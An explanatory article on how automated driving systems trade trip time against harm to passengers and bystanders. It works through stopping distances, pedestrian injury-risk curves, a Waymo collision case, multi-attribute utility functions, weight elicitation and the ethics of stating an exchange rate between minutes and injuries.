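# Setting trade-offs between trip time and harm to passengers and bystanders in automated driving

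## Where trip time and safety conflict in ordinary driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without continuous human control under stated conditions, such as within a mapped city or on motorways in dry weather. The vehicle arrives sooner if it drives faster, leaves smaller gaps or yields less often, but each of these makes injury more likely. Human drivers make this trade-off case by case, mostly without noticing. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that developers can't do this and must build the trade-off into the software for all their vehicles at once.

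To set the trade-off between trip time and safety openly, a developer needs a few terms from decision analysis. An *attribute* is a measured quantity that stands for an objective, such as minutes of trip time, injuries to occupants (the people inside the automated vehicle), or injuries to people outside it (pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other vehicles). A *utility function* combines the values of all the attributes into one number, in the simplest case by a weighted sum, so that the developer can rank the options. The *weight* on an attribute sets how much a change from its worst to its best value counts relative to the same change in another attribute. Because the outcome of a manoeuvre is uncertain, the developer ranks options by *expected utility*, the average utility over the possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. *Risk* is the probability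 of a harm multiplied by its severity, for one person or summed over several.

### Who gains the time and who runs the risk

The conflict is clearest in the choice of speed. A car that keeps its speed past a parked van saves its occupants a few seconds, but if the van hides a crossing, the person about to step out bears nearly all of the added risk. Other people are also more likely to misjudge a car's speed when it is going faster, according to the Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Fact sheet* (2023). *Speed and speed management*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that crash risk is higher for drivers who exceed the average speed on a road but not for those who drive below it. This gives little support to the worry that a cautious vehicle creates danger by driving slower than the traffic around it.

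At a junction, the risk is divided differently between a vehicle's occupants and other people. A vehicle waiting to turn across oncoming traffic can save time by taking a short gap, but if the gap proves too short, the oncoming car hits it in the side. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British review of crash research, explains injury in terms of each party's change in speed. When a car at 40 mph hits an identical stationary car in the side, both change speed by about 20 mph, but people tolerate side impacts less well. In one Australian analysis that the review covers, the risk of serious injury reached 10% at a change of 20 to 24 km/h in a side impact and 30 km/h in a head-on one. Taking a short gap therefore endangers the turning car's occupants, who gain the time, at least as much as the people in the other car, provided that the two cars are of similar weight.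 The European Commission notes that when vehicles differ in weight, the lighter one absorbs most of the energy, and it is not unusual on today's roads for one car to weigh three times as much as another.

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about an overtaking case. A passenger in an automated car has an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car keeps its speed. A cyclist ahead is riding at half that speed, and the car is not allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines into the opposite lane, which is currently empty. Every minute behind the cyclist delays the passenger by half a minute. The car could squeeze past within its lane, which puts the risk on the cyclist. It could also cross the lines and leave the cyclist plenty of room, but this puts the occupants and anyone coming round the bend at risk of a head-on crash.

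Route choice can create the same conflict. In the United States, 18% of vehicle occupants who die in crashes die on roads with limits under 40 mph, and occupant deaths spike at 55 mph, according to *Pedestrian deaths often occur at safe speeds*, a post by Smart Growth America, which advocates for safer street design. Pedestrians tend to die on roads built for moderate speeds, where drivers are fairly safe. These figures are counts of deaths, not rates per kilometre, so they don't show the risk of any one trip. Still, a shortcut along a shopping street that saves two minutes over the ring road probably shifts risk from the occupants to people on foot. This conflict doesn't arise where the quickest route is a motorway with no pedestrians on it.

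Occupants benefit most from faster trips, but other people benefit too. A car that drives slowly past every parked van delays the people behind it, and an empty robotaxi that drives faster saves time for its operator and its next customer.

### The hidden crossing, worked through

Suppose that a parked van hides a crossing and a pedestrian steps out 15 m in front of the car. The system takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², hard braking on a dry road. The car stays in its lane and the pedestrian stays in its path. From speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking rate $a$, the car needs a distance of

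$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) that is 4.2 m of reaction and 5.0 m of braking, about 9 m in all, and the car stops with 6 m to spare. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) it is 6.9 m and 13.8 m, about 21 m. If the pedestrian is at distance $D$ and the car cannot stop in time, the speed at impact is

$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)},$$

which for 50 km/h and 15 m comes to about 32 km/h. Over a 100 m stretch, the higher speed saves 4.8 s.

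| Speed | Time for 100 m | Stopping distance | Impact speed, pedestrian at 15 m | Impact speed, pedestrian at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.0 s | 9 m | no impact | 14 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 9.0 s | 14 m | no impact | 34 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 7.2 s | 21 m | 32 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 6.0 s | 28 m | 49 km/h | 60 km/h |

The harm added per second saved varies with speed. Going from 50 to 60 km/h saves 1.2 s but raises the impact speed at 15 m by 17 km/h, because the car travels farther before the brakes take effect and then has more energy to lose. A car at 41 km/h can just stop within 15 m, so it avoids this pedestrian and keeps two thirds of the 4.8 s saving. If the pedestrian steps out at 8 m instead (last column), a car travelling at 40 km/h hits them at 34 km/h, and even one at 30 km/h cannot avoid the collision. No single speed is safe at every distance, but driving more slowly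 makes collisions rarer and lowers the impact speed in those that still happen.

To compare speeds, then, one has to add up over the places where a pedestrian might appear, including the overwhelmingly likely case that nobody does. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a basic formula for such a sum. For a choice of path with possible outcomes $x \in X$,

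$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X),$$

where $s(x)$ is the severity of an outcome and $P(x \mid X)$ its probability given the choice. Goodall considers the probabilities the harder part technically and the severities the harder part morally.

### From impact speed to injury

The standard pooled estimate of severity comes from *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which combined 20 studies from six countries. The 15 studies that dealt with deaths covered 36,138 pedestrians hit by the front of a vehicle. The odds of death rise by 11% on average for each extra km/h. The risk of death is 5% at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10% at 37, 29% at 50 and 50% at 59. By interpolation, the risk is about 6% for the example's 32 km/h impact and about 26% for its 49 km/h impact.

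Shrinivas, Bastien and colleagues (2023), in *Parameters influencing pedestrian injury and severity*, left impact speed out of their meta-analysis because they took Hussain and colleagues to have established that severity increases with speed. It surely does, but the risk at a given speed is less settled. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, analysed 202 recent American crashes and found that the risk of death reached 10% only at about 50 km/h. For an average adult and an average vehicle height, their formula gives a risk of death of about 1% at the example's 32 km/h.

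The sixfold gap matters when weighing deaths against trip time, and much of it probably comes from sampling. Mild collisions often go unreported, so deaths are overrepresented in crash databases, and a curve fitted to such data without correction overestimates the risk of death. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this with national crash figures. Hussain and colleagues checked whether weighted studies gave different results, but they compared how steeply the odds of death rise with speed, and an excess of deaths in the sample mainly raises the whole curve without changing its steepness. Other weighted data support the lower figure. A British analysis that the Road Safety Foundation reviews gives a 7% risk at 30 mph (48 km/h), and German work that Monfort and Mueller cite gives 10% at 56 km/h. The lower figures therefore look like the better guide for adults. They are no guide for children,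 whom Monfort and Mueller excluded, and Monfort and Mueller's estimate at low speeds cannot rest on many deaths.

The pedestrian in the example could also survive with serious injuries. On Monfort and Mueller's formula, the chance of a serious or fatal injury is roughly one in five. This risk reaches 10% at 24 km/h in their analysis, and at 20 and 29 km/h in two other analyses in the Road Safety Foundation's review, all below the impact speed in the example. The vehicle's shape also matters, mostly at higher speeds. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious or fatal injury is 52% with a front end as high as the median passenger car's and 91% with one as high as the median pickup's.

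The occupants of a car that hits a pedestrian hardly feel the collision. The Road Safety Foundation explains that the car barely changes speed, while the pedestrian's speed changes by an amount about equal to the car's speed at impact. If a 2,000 kg car hits an 80 kg adult at 32 km/h, the collision slows the car by a little over 1 km/h. The occupants still face a jolt from the brakes and the chance of being hit from behind. According to German figures in the same review, a pedestrian of median age has a 10% risk of serious injury when hit by a car at 29 km/h, while a car driver reaches that risk in a head-on collision with another car at a closing speed of 112 km/h.

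Developers have curves of this kind. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a study on the research pages of Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, estimates a pedestrian's injury risk from collision speed and the pedestrian's age, sex, and height relative to the bumper.

### A real case, and the difference from a trolley problem

A case similar to the worked example occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting the child, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company reported minor injuries. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision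 with Student Pedestrian* (2026), so no passenger's trip time or safety was at stake.

After one of its cars hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school, Waymo defended the car by saying that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). That comparison seems to start when the child comes into view and take the approach speed as given. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating the seconds before. NHTSA's opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), says the investigation will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with double-parked vehicles and other children around. The Road Safety Foundation recommends 10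 mph for places like this, though it concedes that such speeds are far below what people drive now.

Much of the writing on the ethics of automated vehicles uses cases modelled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In those cases the outcomes are certain, the choice is made once, and harm to somebody is already unavoidable. With the parked van, the developer chooses a speed before any pedestrian has appeared, and most likely none will. That speed affects the small probability of hitting someone and whether the impact would be at, say, 32 km/h or 48 km/h. Goodall borrows the term *inevitable collision state* from robotics for a situation in which every possible path ends in a crash. If the car can only brake, it enters such a state at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, but not at 30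 km/h. A trolley problem can arise only after the car has entered that state. Because the same software will drive many cars past parked vans, the question of whether anyone may trade a stranger's safety for a passenger's time is much more about the standing policy on speed than about any single pass.

Small risks on each trip add up across a fleet. NHTSA estimates that 3,067 vehicles ran the same Waymo system as the car in Santa Monica. Suppose, for illustration, that each passes ten vans like the one in the example every day, and that a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead in one pass in a million. The fleet then makes about 11 million passes a year. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves about 15,000 hours of travel a year, which passengers would notice only as a slightly quicker ride. At 50 km/h the fleet also hits about 11 people a year, killing or seriously injuring two of them, while at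 30 km/h it hits none of the 11. Hussain and colleagues' curve implies about one death every year and a half at the higher speed, and Monfort and Mueller's implies about one every nine years.

Police have to stop human drivers one at a time, but regulators already treat automated driving behaviour as a property of the fleet. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school bus safety rules (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

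## How a utility function combines trip time and harm

Anyone setting one speed policy for thousands of cars needs to decide explicitly how much risk, and to whom, is acceptable to save a minute. Multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision analysis that deals with conflicting objectives and uncertain outcomes, provides a procedure for working out the answer and conditions under which a short formula represents it correctly. The standard text is Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Panchal's Purdue University course module, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, goes through the book's central chapters step by step.

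The decision maker may be a developer, a regulator or, within limits, the owner of a vehicle. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, splits the work into four steps: structure the problem, quantify the uncertainties, quantify the decision maker's preferences, and evaluate the alternatives. He considers quantifying preferences the weakest step. That is also true of driving, because crash data and injury curves cover the uncertainties at least roughly, but crash data don't show how much a minute of trip time is worth.

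### Objectives and how to measure them

An objective is something the decision maker wants to achieve by making the decision. For a summer vacation, the objectives might be to see a new part of the country, to be active outdoors and to keep costs down (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008). *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2022) presents a general tree of objectives for driving that governments, manufacturers and passengers can each adapt. The table below condenses a list of objectives from *Towards Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems* (Jamson, Risvas and colleagues, 2021), a short conference paper that Naveiro and Ríos Insua co-wrote.

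| Objective | Natural measure | Other measures on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter trip | Time | Money value of the time |
| Less fuel | Money | |
| Comfort of driver and passengers | | Constructed scale; movement of the vehicle |
| Fewer injuries (inside and outside separately) | Number of injuries | Constructed scale; number of people in hospital |
| Fewer deaths (inside and outside separately) | Number of deaths | Constructed scale; value of a statistical life |
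| Respect for people (inside and outside separately) | Probability of death or injury | Constructed scale; value of a statistical injury |
| Less damage to the vehicle and to infrastructure | Money | |
| Less environmental impact, local and global | Money | Emissions |
| Manufacturer's reputation; public perceptions | | Constructed scale; media attention |

A natural measure counts the objective itself. Discomfort has no natural unit, so someone has to construct a scale for it, say from 0 to 10. A proxy is a quantity that tends to go along with the objective and is easier to observe. Proxies can mislead. For example, the number of people in hospital leaves out an injured pedestrian who goes home, and it counts a one-night stay the same as a month-long one. The value of a statistical life, which is the money a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected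 death, belongs to a different way of finding the weights.

Overlapping objectives can also lead to double counting, which Abbas (2010) warns against in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. Someone who buys a house and already counts its total cost shouldn't count the maintenance cost again, unless they also value low maintenance for its own sake. In the list for driving, injuries and reputation overlap in this way. A pedestrian's death would count once as a death and again through press coverage, so a reported death would count for more than an unreported one. A manufacturer may want to include its reputation anyway, but a regulator has little reason to.

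Three attributes are enough to show how the rest works: trip time, harm to occupants and harm to people outside.

### Best and worst values, and the scale between them

The decision maker next fixes a best and a worst value for each attribute. Suppose a trip takes between 20 and 30 minutes, and the harm to each group lies between 0 and 0.001 expected injuries per trip. The worst value for either group, an average of one injury per thousand trips, is far too dangerous for a real service, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

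Each attribute then gets its own utility $u_i$, which is 0 at the worst value and 1 at the best. For values in between, Abbas describes asking the decision maker to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. For example, the choice could be between a trip that is certain to take 24 minutes and one that takes 20 minutes with probability $p$ and 30 minutes otherwise. The utility of 24 minutes is the value of $p$ at which the decision maker has no preference. If it is 0.6, this point lies on a straight line between the utilities of the best and worst times. If it is 0.7, the decision maker dislikes gambling on arrival times, perhaps because they have a train to catch.

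Such curves can bend a good deal. In Panchal's main example, taken from Keeney and Raiffa, a fire department wants to know what a minute of response time is worth. The decision maker judges a ladder truck certain to arrive in 4.5 minutes to be as good as one with an even chance of arriving in 1 or 7 minutes, which average 4. Panchal fits the curve $u(t) = 0.0998\,(1 - e^{0.12t})$ to this answer and two end points, $u = 0$ for an immediate arrival and $u = -1$ for an arrival after 20 minutes. On this curve, a further minute lowers utility almost three times as much after 10 minutes as after 1.

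If harm is measured as *expected* injuries per trip, it is already an average over possible outcomes, so a decision maker who follows expected utility must make utility linear in it. One crash that injures ten people then counts as exactly as bad as ten crashes that injure one person each. A decision maker who considers the single large crash worse has to apply a curved utility function to the number of injuries that actually occur.

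### When a short formula is enough

The decision maker could directly judge every combination of trip time, harm inside the vehicle and harm outside it. With ten levels of each, that would take 1,000 judgments, most of them hard to make. Only a few are needed if preferences about some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. The theory uses two conditions of this kind.

Trip time and outside harm, as a pair, are *preferentially independent* of inside harm if, when outcomes are certain, the decision maker would give up the same number of minutes to prevent an injury outside, however much harm there is inside. Trip time is *utility independent* of harm if the decision maker's choices between gambles on trip time stay the same at every fixed level of harm.

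A decision maker can check these conditions by answering questions. In Panchal's example, an analyst asks a fire department to assume that the second ladder truck takes 6 minutes to arrive, then asks what certain arrival time for the first truck would be as good as an even chance of 1 or 5 minutes. The analyst repeats the question with the second truck at 8 minutes. If the answer changes, utility independence fails. Keeney ran this kind of check with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts and had to balance running short against letting blood go out of date. Her answers confirmed utility independence.

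Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, showed that as many checks as there are attributes are enough, and that each check involves only a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one. For driving, the three checks could be these:

- The exchange between minutes and injuries inside doesn't depend on the level of harm outside.
- The exchange between minutes and injuries outside doesn't depend on the level of harm inside.
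- Choices between gambles on trip time don't depend on either kind of harm.

If all three hold, the utility function has one of two forms. The additive form is a weighted sum,

$$U = \sum_i k_i u_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$. The multiplicative form is

$$1 + K U = \prod_i (1 + K k_i u_i), \qquad \text{where} \qquad 1 + K = \prod_i (1 + K k_i).$$

The equation on the right makes $U$ equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. In both forms, $k_i$ is the utility of an outcome that is best on attribute $i$ and worst on every other attribute.

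The constant $K$ depends only on the weights. With three attributes, multiplying out the equation for $K$ and dividing by $K$ gives

$$1 = (k_1 + k_2 + k_3) + K(k_1k_2 + k_1k_3 + k_2k_3) + K^2 k_1k_2k_3.$$

If the weights sum to 1, $K = 0$ solves this, so the product terms drop out of the utility function and it becomes additive. For weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, which sum to 1.2, the equation becomes $0.054K^2 + 0.45K + 0.2 = 0$, with solutions of about $-0.47$ and $-7.86$. Keeney's theorem requires $K$ to be greater than $-1$, so $K$ is about $-0.47$. $K$ is always negative when the weights sum to more than 1 and positive when they sum to less than 1.

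### Outcomes that are bad on two attributes at once

Suppose the weights are 0.3 for arriving ten minutes late, 0.3 for an injured occupant and 0.6 for an injured person outside the vehicle. These weights only illustrate what $K$ does; nobody should rate a ten-minute delay equal to an injured occupant. Compared with a trip on which all goes well, the losses of utility are as follows.

| What goes wrong | Utility lost | Sum of the separate losses |
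|---|---|---|
| Late arrival only | 0.185 | |
| Injured occupant only | 0.185 | |
| Injured person outside only | 0.442 | |
| Late arrival and injured occupant | 0.400 | 0.370 |
| Injured occupant and injured person outside | 0.700 | 0.627 |
| All three | 1.000 | 0.812 |

With a negative $K$, two bad results on the same trip are worse than the same two results on separate trips. This can change the ranking of driving policies. Suppose one policy leads, once in a million trips, to a crash that injures both an occupant and a cyclist. Another leads, once in a million trips, to a crash that injures only an occupant and, at the same rate, to a crash that injures only a cyclist. The expected number of injuries is the same. An additive function gives the two policies the same score, while the function in the table ranks the policy with separate crashes higher.

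That comparison also tests whether the additive form is right. Panchal explains that it is right only if the decision maker cares about the chances of each attribute separately, not about which results occur together. The test works only if the attributes describe what actually happens on a trip, because a function of the *expected* numbers of injuries inside and outside the vehicle gives both policies the same utility, whatever the value of $K$.

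Panchal calls attributes with a negative $K$ substitutes, because a good result on one partly makes up for a bad result on the other. The fire department's two ladder trucks are substitutes, because the second truck's arrival time matters more when the first is slow. Attributes with a positive $K$ are complements, and a bad result on one matters less when the result on the other is already bad. Trip time and injury look like complements, because few passengers still care about being three minutes late when a pedestrian has been injured.

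The multiplicative form has only one $K$, so it can't make time and injury complements while making injuries inside and outside the vehicle substitutes. This case also fails Keeney's first check, because if minutes stop mattering once somebody outside is hurt, the trade-off between minutes and injuries inside has changed. Jamson and colleagues propose multiplicative functions because they expect most people's preferences to satisfy the independence conditions, but they offer no test of this, and this example is a reason to doubt it.

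The multilinear form is more general, with a separate constant for each combination of attributes, but it requires more questions. Keeney describes its use in aviation by Yntema and Klem, who asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge how safe a landing would be given the cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They then showed each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared his choices with those his utility function implied, and judged the match satisfactory.

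For ordinary driving, the simpler forms can probably leave out the interaction between trip time and injury with little error. Injuries are so rare, and the minutes at stake so few, that this interaction adds almost nothing to expected utility. Keeney also accepts the simple forms as approximations when the conditions don't hold exactly. The interaction between harm inside and harm outside is harder to dismiss, since one crash often causes both. Even so, Jamson and colleagues' worked example uses weights of 0.1 on trip time, 0.1 on inside safety and 0.8 on outside safety. These sum to 1, so their multiplicative function reduces to a weighted sum.

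### Getting weights out of people

One way to find the weights is to compare *swings*, which are improvements in a single attribute from its worst level to its best. The decision maker imagines a trip with every attribute at its worst level, lasting 30 minutes with 0.001 expected injuries inside the vehicle and 0.001 outside. They then pick the attribute they would most like to move to its best level and rate that improvement against the others. Someone who gives 80 points to the improvement in outside harm and 10 points to each of the others has weights of 0.8 for outside harm and 0.1 each for trip time and inside harm.

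Another way is to ask for a point of *indifference*. If one trip takes 30 minutes and puts nobody outside the vehicle at risk, and another takes 20 minutes, how much risk to people outside on the quicker trip would make the two equally good? For someone with the weights above, the answer should be 0.000125 expected injuries, or one injury in 8,000 trips. The fire department answered similar questions about its two ladder trucks. It judged arrivals at 3 and 8 minutes to be as good as arrivals at 4 and 5.7 minutes, so a minute of the first truck's time was worth 2.3 minutes of the second's. With a second answer of this kind, the analyst had two equations and used them to calculate weights of 0.66 and 0.19.

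The two methods often give different answers for the same person. A decision maker may readily split 100 points 80-10-10 but then be unwilling to accept one injury in 8,000 trips to save ten minutes on each. Panchal's last step is to look for such inconsistencies and repeat the process.

Dividing 100 points also makes the weights sum to 1, which assumes the additive form before anyone has tested whether it holds. To leave $K$ open, the analyst has to find at least one weight with a gamble. The decision maker compares a guaranteed trip that is best on outside harm and worst on everything else with a gamble between the best and worst possible trips. The weight on outside harm is the probability of the best trip at which the decision maker finds the two options equally good.

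Software can also adjust the weights in response to complaints. *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024) uses an additive utility for routes and changes its weights when users complain about problems such as noise or bumps. The method searches for new weights that stay close to the old ones, avoid what the user complained about, and keep certain attributes ranked above others. This makes sense for comfort, which passengers feel directly, but it would be a poor way to set the weight on harm to people outside the car, because passengers can't feel a one-in-a-million risk and the pedestrians put at risk have no way to submit a complaint.

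### Where ethics enters

Jamson and colleagues recommend utility functions partly as an alternative to collecting public judgments on trolley problems. Designers, owners and policymakers could use such a function to adapt a vehicle's behaviour to their own ethical position. According to the paper, the ethics of such a function lie mainly in its functional form, objectives, attributes and weights.

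The weights determine how much harm to passengers counts relative to harm to bystanders. If trip time and harm to passengers each have a weight of 0.1, harm to bystanders has a weight of 0.8, and both kinds of harm have the same range, one injury to a bystander counts as much as eight injuries to passengers. A manufacturer that wants to sell cars may prefer the reverse. Whether either weighting is fair to passengers and bystanders is a separate question.

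The choice of objectives comes earlier and is easier to overlook. A developer who lists "injuries" as one objective has decided that it doesn't matter who bears them. If injuries inside and outside the vehicle are listed separately, the developer can still give them equal weight, but has to do so deliberately. Jamson and colleagues also list respect for people, with each person's probability of death or injury as a natural measure. This lets a decision maker consider how much risk falls on one cyclist, even when the total number of injuries stays the same.

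The attributes used to measure objectives can change the ethics of a utility function even when the objectives stay the same. If trip time means only the occupants' time, the function doesn't count the delay to people on a full bus that the car holds up. If harm means hospital admissions, the function leaves out minor injuries, which are much of the harm that low-speed collisions do to pedestrians.

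In a weighted sum, harms count the same whether they occur together or separately, while a multiplicative function can give the two cases different values. Someone who thinks that no time saving justifies any added risk to a stranger needs a different kind of rule, because under both forms, if time has any positive weight, some time saving outweighs some risk.

The framework makes these choices visible, which is an advantage over a planner whose trade-offs nobody has written down, but it doesn't determine who should make them. Caballero and colleagues leave that to each stakeholder, whereas Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, aim to reflect society's preferences.

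### The exchange rate between minutes and injuries

Once the form and weights are set, the decision maker can rank the options by expected utility. Suppose one route takes 22 minutes with 0.0003 expected injuries outside the vehicle, another takes 26 minutes with 0.0002, and the harm inside is the same on both. With weights of 0.1 on time and 0.8 on outside harm, and straight-line utilities over the ranges above, the quicker route scores $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.64$ on these two attributes. The slower route scores $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$, so it is better.

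Scores like these are hard to judge by eye. The *exchange rate*, the trip time that the function treats as equal in value to one injury, is much easier. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off in the same spirit, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. In an additive function with straight-line utilities, a minute is worth the weight on time divided by the range of time, and an injury is worth the weight on harm divided by the range of harm. The exchange rate is therefore

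$$\frac{k_{\text{harm}} / R_{\text{harm}}}{k_{\text{time}} / R_{\text{time}}} = \frac{0.8 / 0.001}{0.1 / 10} = \frac{800}{0.01} = 80{,}000 \text{ minutes per injury},$$

where $R$ is the range from worst to best. That is about eight weeks. In the choice of route, the quicker option saves 4 minutes and adds 0.0001 expected injuries, which are worth 8 minutes at this rate, so it loses.

The exchange rate can also be applied to the earlier example of the parked van. Passing the van at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves 4.8 s, or 0.08 minutes, and on the assumptions made there, the vehicle hits a pedestrian once in a million passes. If each collision counts as one injury, the added harm per pass is worth 80,000 minutes divided by a million, which is also 0.08 minutes, so the two speeds tie. If only serious and fatal injuries count, which result from about one collision in five, the speeds tie at 400,000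 minutes per injury, and a rate of 80,000 favours 50 km/h.

Any utility function that rewards speed and penalises crashes sets a trade-off between the two, even if its designers never calculated it. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, tested software that decides when a car should hand control to its driver. Their simulated road is divided into equal cells. The car gains 0.2 points per cell at speed 2 and 0.3 at speed 3, and loses 100 points if it hits a rock. Driving 1,000 cells at speed 3 instead of speed 2 therefore offsets one collision. It saves 167 time steps, or about 83 seconds if each step lasts half a second, which the paper gives as typical. They chose these numbers only to run a test, and the obstacle was a rock, but a developer who copied them into a real planner would be valuing a crash at about 83 seconds of trip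 time.

### Why a weight means nothing without its range

The weights of 0.1 and 0.8 gave an exchange rate of 80,000 minutes per injury only because harm ranged from 0 to 0.001 expected injuries. If the decision maker widens the range to 0.01 and keeps the weights, the rate falls to 8,000 minutes, so each injury counts for a tenth as much even though the weights look just as protective of people outside the vehicle.

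| Range of outside harm, expected injuries per trip | Exchange rate at weights 0.1 and 0.8 | Better speed past the van, 30 or 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0001 | 800,000 minutes (18 months) | 30 km/h |
| 0 to 0.001 | 80,000 minutes (8 weeks) | tie |
| 0 to 0.01 | 8,000 minutes (5½ days) | 50 km/h |

To keep the exchange rate at 80,000 with the widest range, the weight on outside harm has to be 80 times, rather than 8 times, the weight on time. If the weight on inside harm stays equal to the weight on time, the three weights become roughly 0.012, 0.012 and 0.976. The range of trip time has the opposite effect on the exchange rate, which doubles if that range doubles and the weights stay the same.

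People are bad at adjusting an attribute's weight to the range of values it covers. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, examined the complaint that weights don't respond to the range when people state how important each attribute is. Two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* support the complaint. They used three ways of asking for weights, and directly stated importance didn't respond to the range. In the experiments of *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people did adjust their weights, but by less than the theory requires. The shortfall was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. A survey that asks whether safety is more important than speed, without saying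 how much of each, therefore can't supply a weight for a driving system.

The problem is worse for a machine that makes many decisions a minute. Decision analysts usually scale each attribute between the best and worst outcomes of the decision at hand. If a motion planner, the software that picks the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, rescaled for every decision but kept its weights fixed, the number of minutes it treated as equal to one injury would change from street to street. Suppose that 4.8 s are at stake both on a quiet road, where the riskiest option carries one expected injury in ten million passes, and beside a school, where it carries one in 100,000. With weights of 0.1 on time and 0.8 on injury, an injury would count as much as 6.4 million minutes on the quiet road and 64,000 beside the school. The planner would therefore accept 100 times as much expected harm to save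 a minute beside the school, where pedestrians are more at risk.

Regulation by weights has the same problem. Jamson and colleagues imagine a regulator that prescribes weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 as an industry standard. A manufacturer could use these weights and still cut the value of an injury to someone outside the vehicle to a tenth by measuring harm over a range ten times as wide. To prevent this, the standard would have to fix the ranges too, or replace the weights with an exchange rate in minutes per injury.

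## Arguments over trading other people's safety for time

A standard that fixed an exchange rate, such as 80,000 minutes per injury, would make explicit how much risk to a pedestrian a passenger's time can justify. Many people find such a number offensive, and even perfect data would not resolve some of their objections. Defenders of stated rates answer that driving any vehicle already involves trading safety for time at some rate.

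### The case for stating a rate

Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, notes that driving always carries some risk. He expects automated vehicles to assess this risk as they drive and decide how much to allow for themselves and for others. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, connect the need to allow some risk with the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot that accepts no chance of a collision finds no permissible path and stops. They also point out that speed limits and rules on following distance already implicitly balance risk against traffic flow.

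A developer who declines to state a rate therefore still applies one. Letting the car pass the parked van at 50 km/h instead of 30 means accepting one collision for every 80,000 minutes saved, even if nobody has calculated that figure. Training the software to imitate human drivers doesn't avoid the choice either, because the software would copy the drivers' unstated rates. It would also copy their tendency to yield more readily to some people than others, depending on the age, race and income of the person waiting to cross.

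Other people can also criticise and correct a stated rate. After a collision, an investigator can check whether the developer underestimated the chance of a pedestrian appearing or put too low a value on not hitting one, two mistakes that need different fixes. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in an article for The Conversation, argues that the hard questions about self-driving cars come from mundane situations such as crosswalks. Because these questions concern everyone in a city, he thinks the city or the whole society has to agree on the answers. That agreement would be hard to reach if the trade-off existed only in a company's code.

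These arguments show that some trade-off is unavoidable, but not that it should use a single rate for exchanging time and risk in any amount. Most of the objections are to using such a rate.

### Objections and replies

The person who might step out from behind the van gains nothing from the 4.8 seconds the passenger saves and never agreed to the risk. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* describes the same pattern around power plants, where a small group often bears the risk while a different group benefits. One reply is that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so the time they gain in a car makes up for the risk they run on foot. That works for an adult who does both about equally, but not for a child who walks to school or anyone who can't afford the ride.

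Defenders can add that requiring individual consent would stop all traffic, including ambulances, because no driver can ask everyone on the pavement. A society can consent only through public rules, as it does with speed limits. This argument supports letting a regulator set the trade-off more than it supports letting a manufacturer do so, since a manufacturer profits from the time saved and would be setting the risk for people who aren't its customers. Neither reply justifies counting a pedestrian's risk the same as a passenger's, and a utility function can give more weight to harm outside the vehicle. Passengers might accept this, since participants in a survey by Krügel were willing to take risks for the benefit of other road users.

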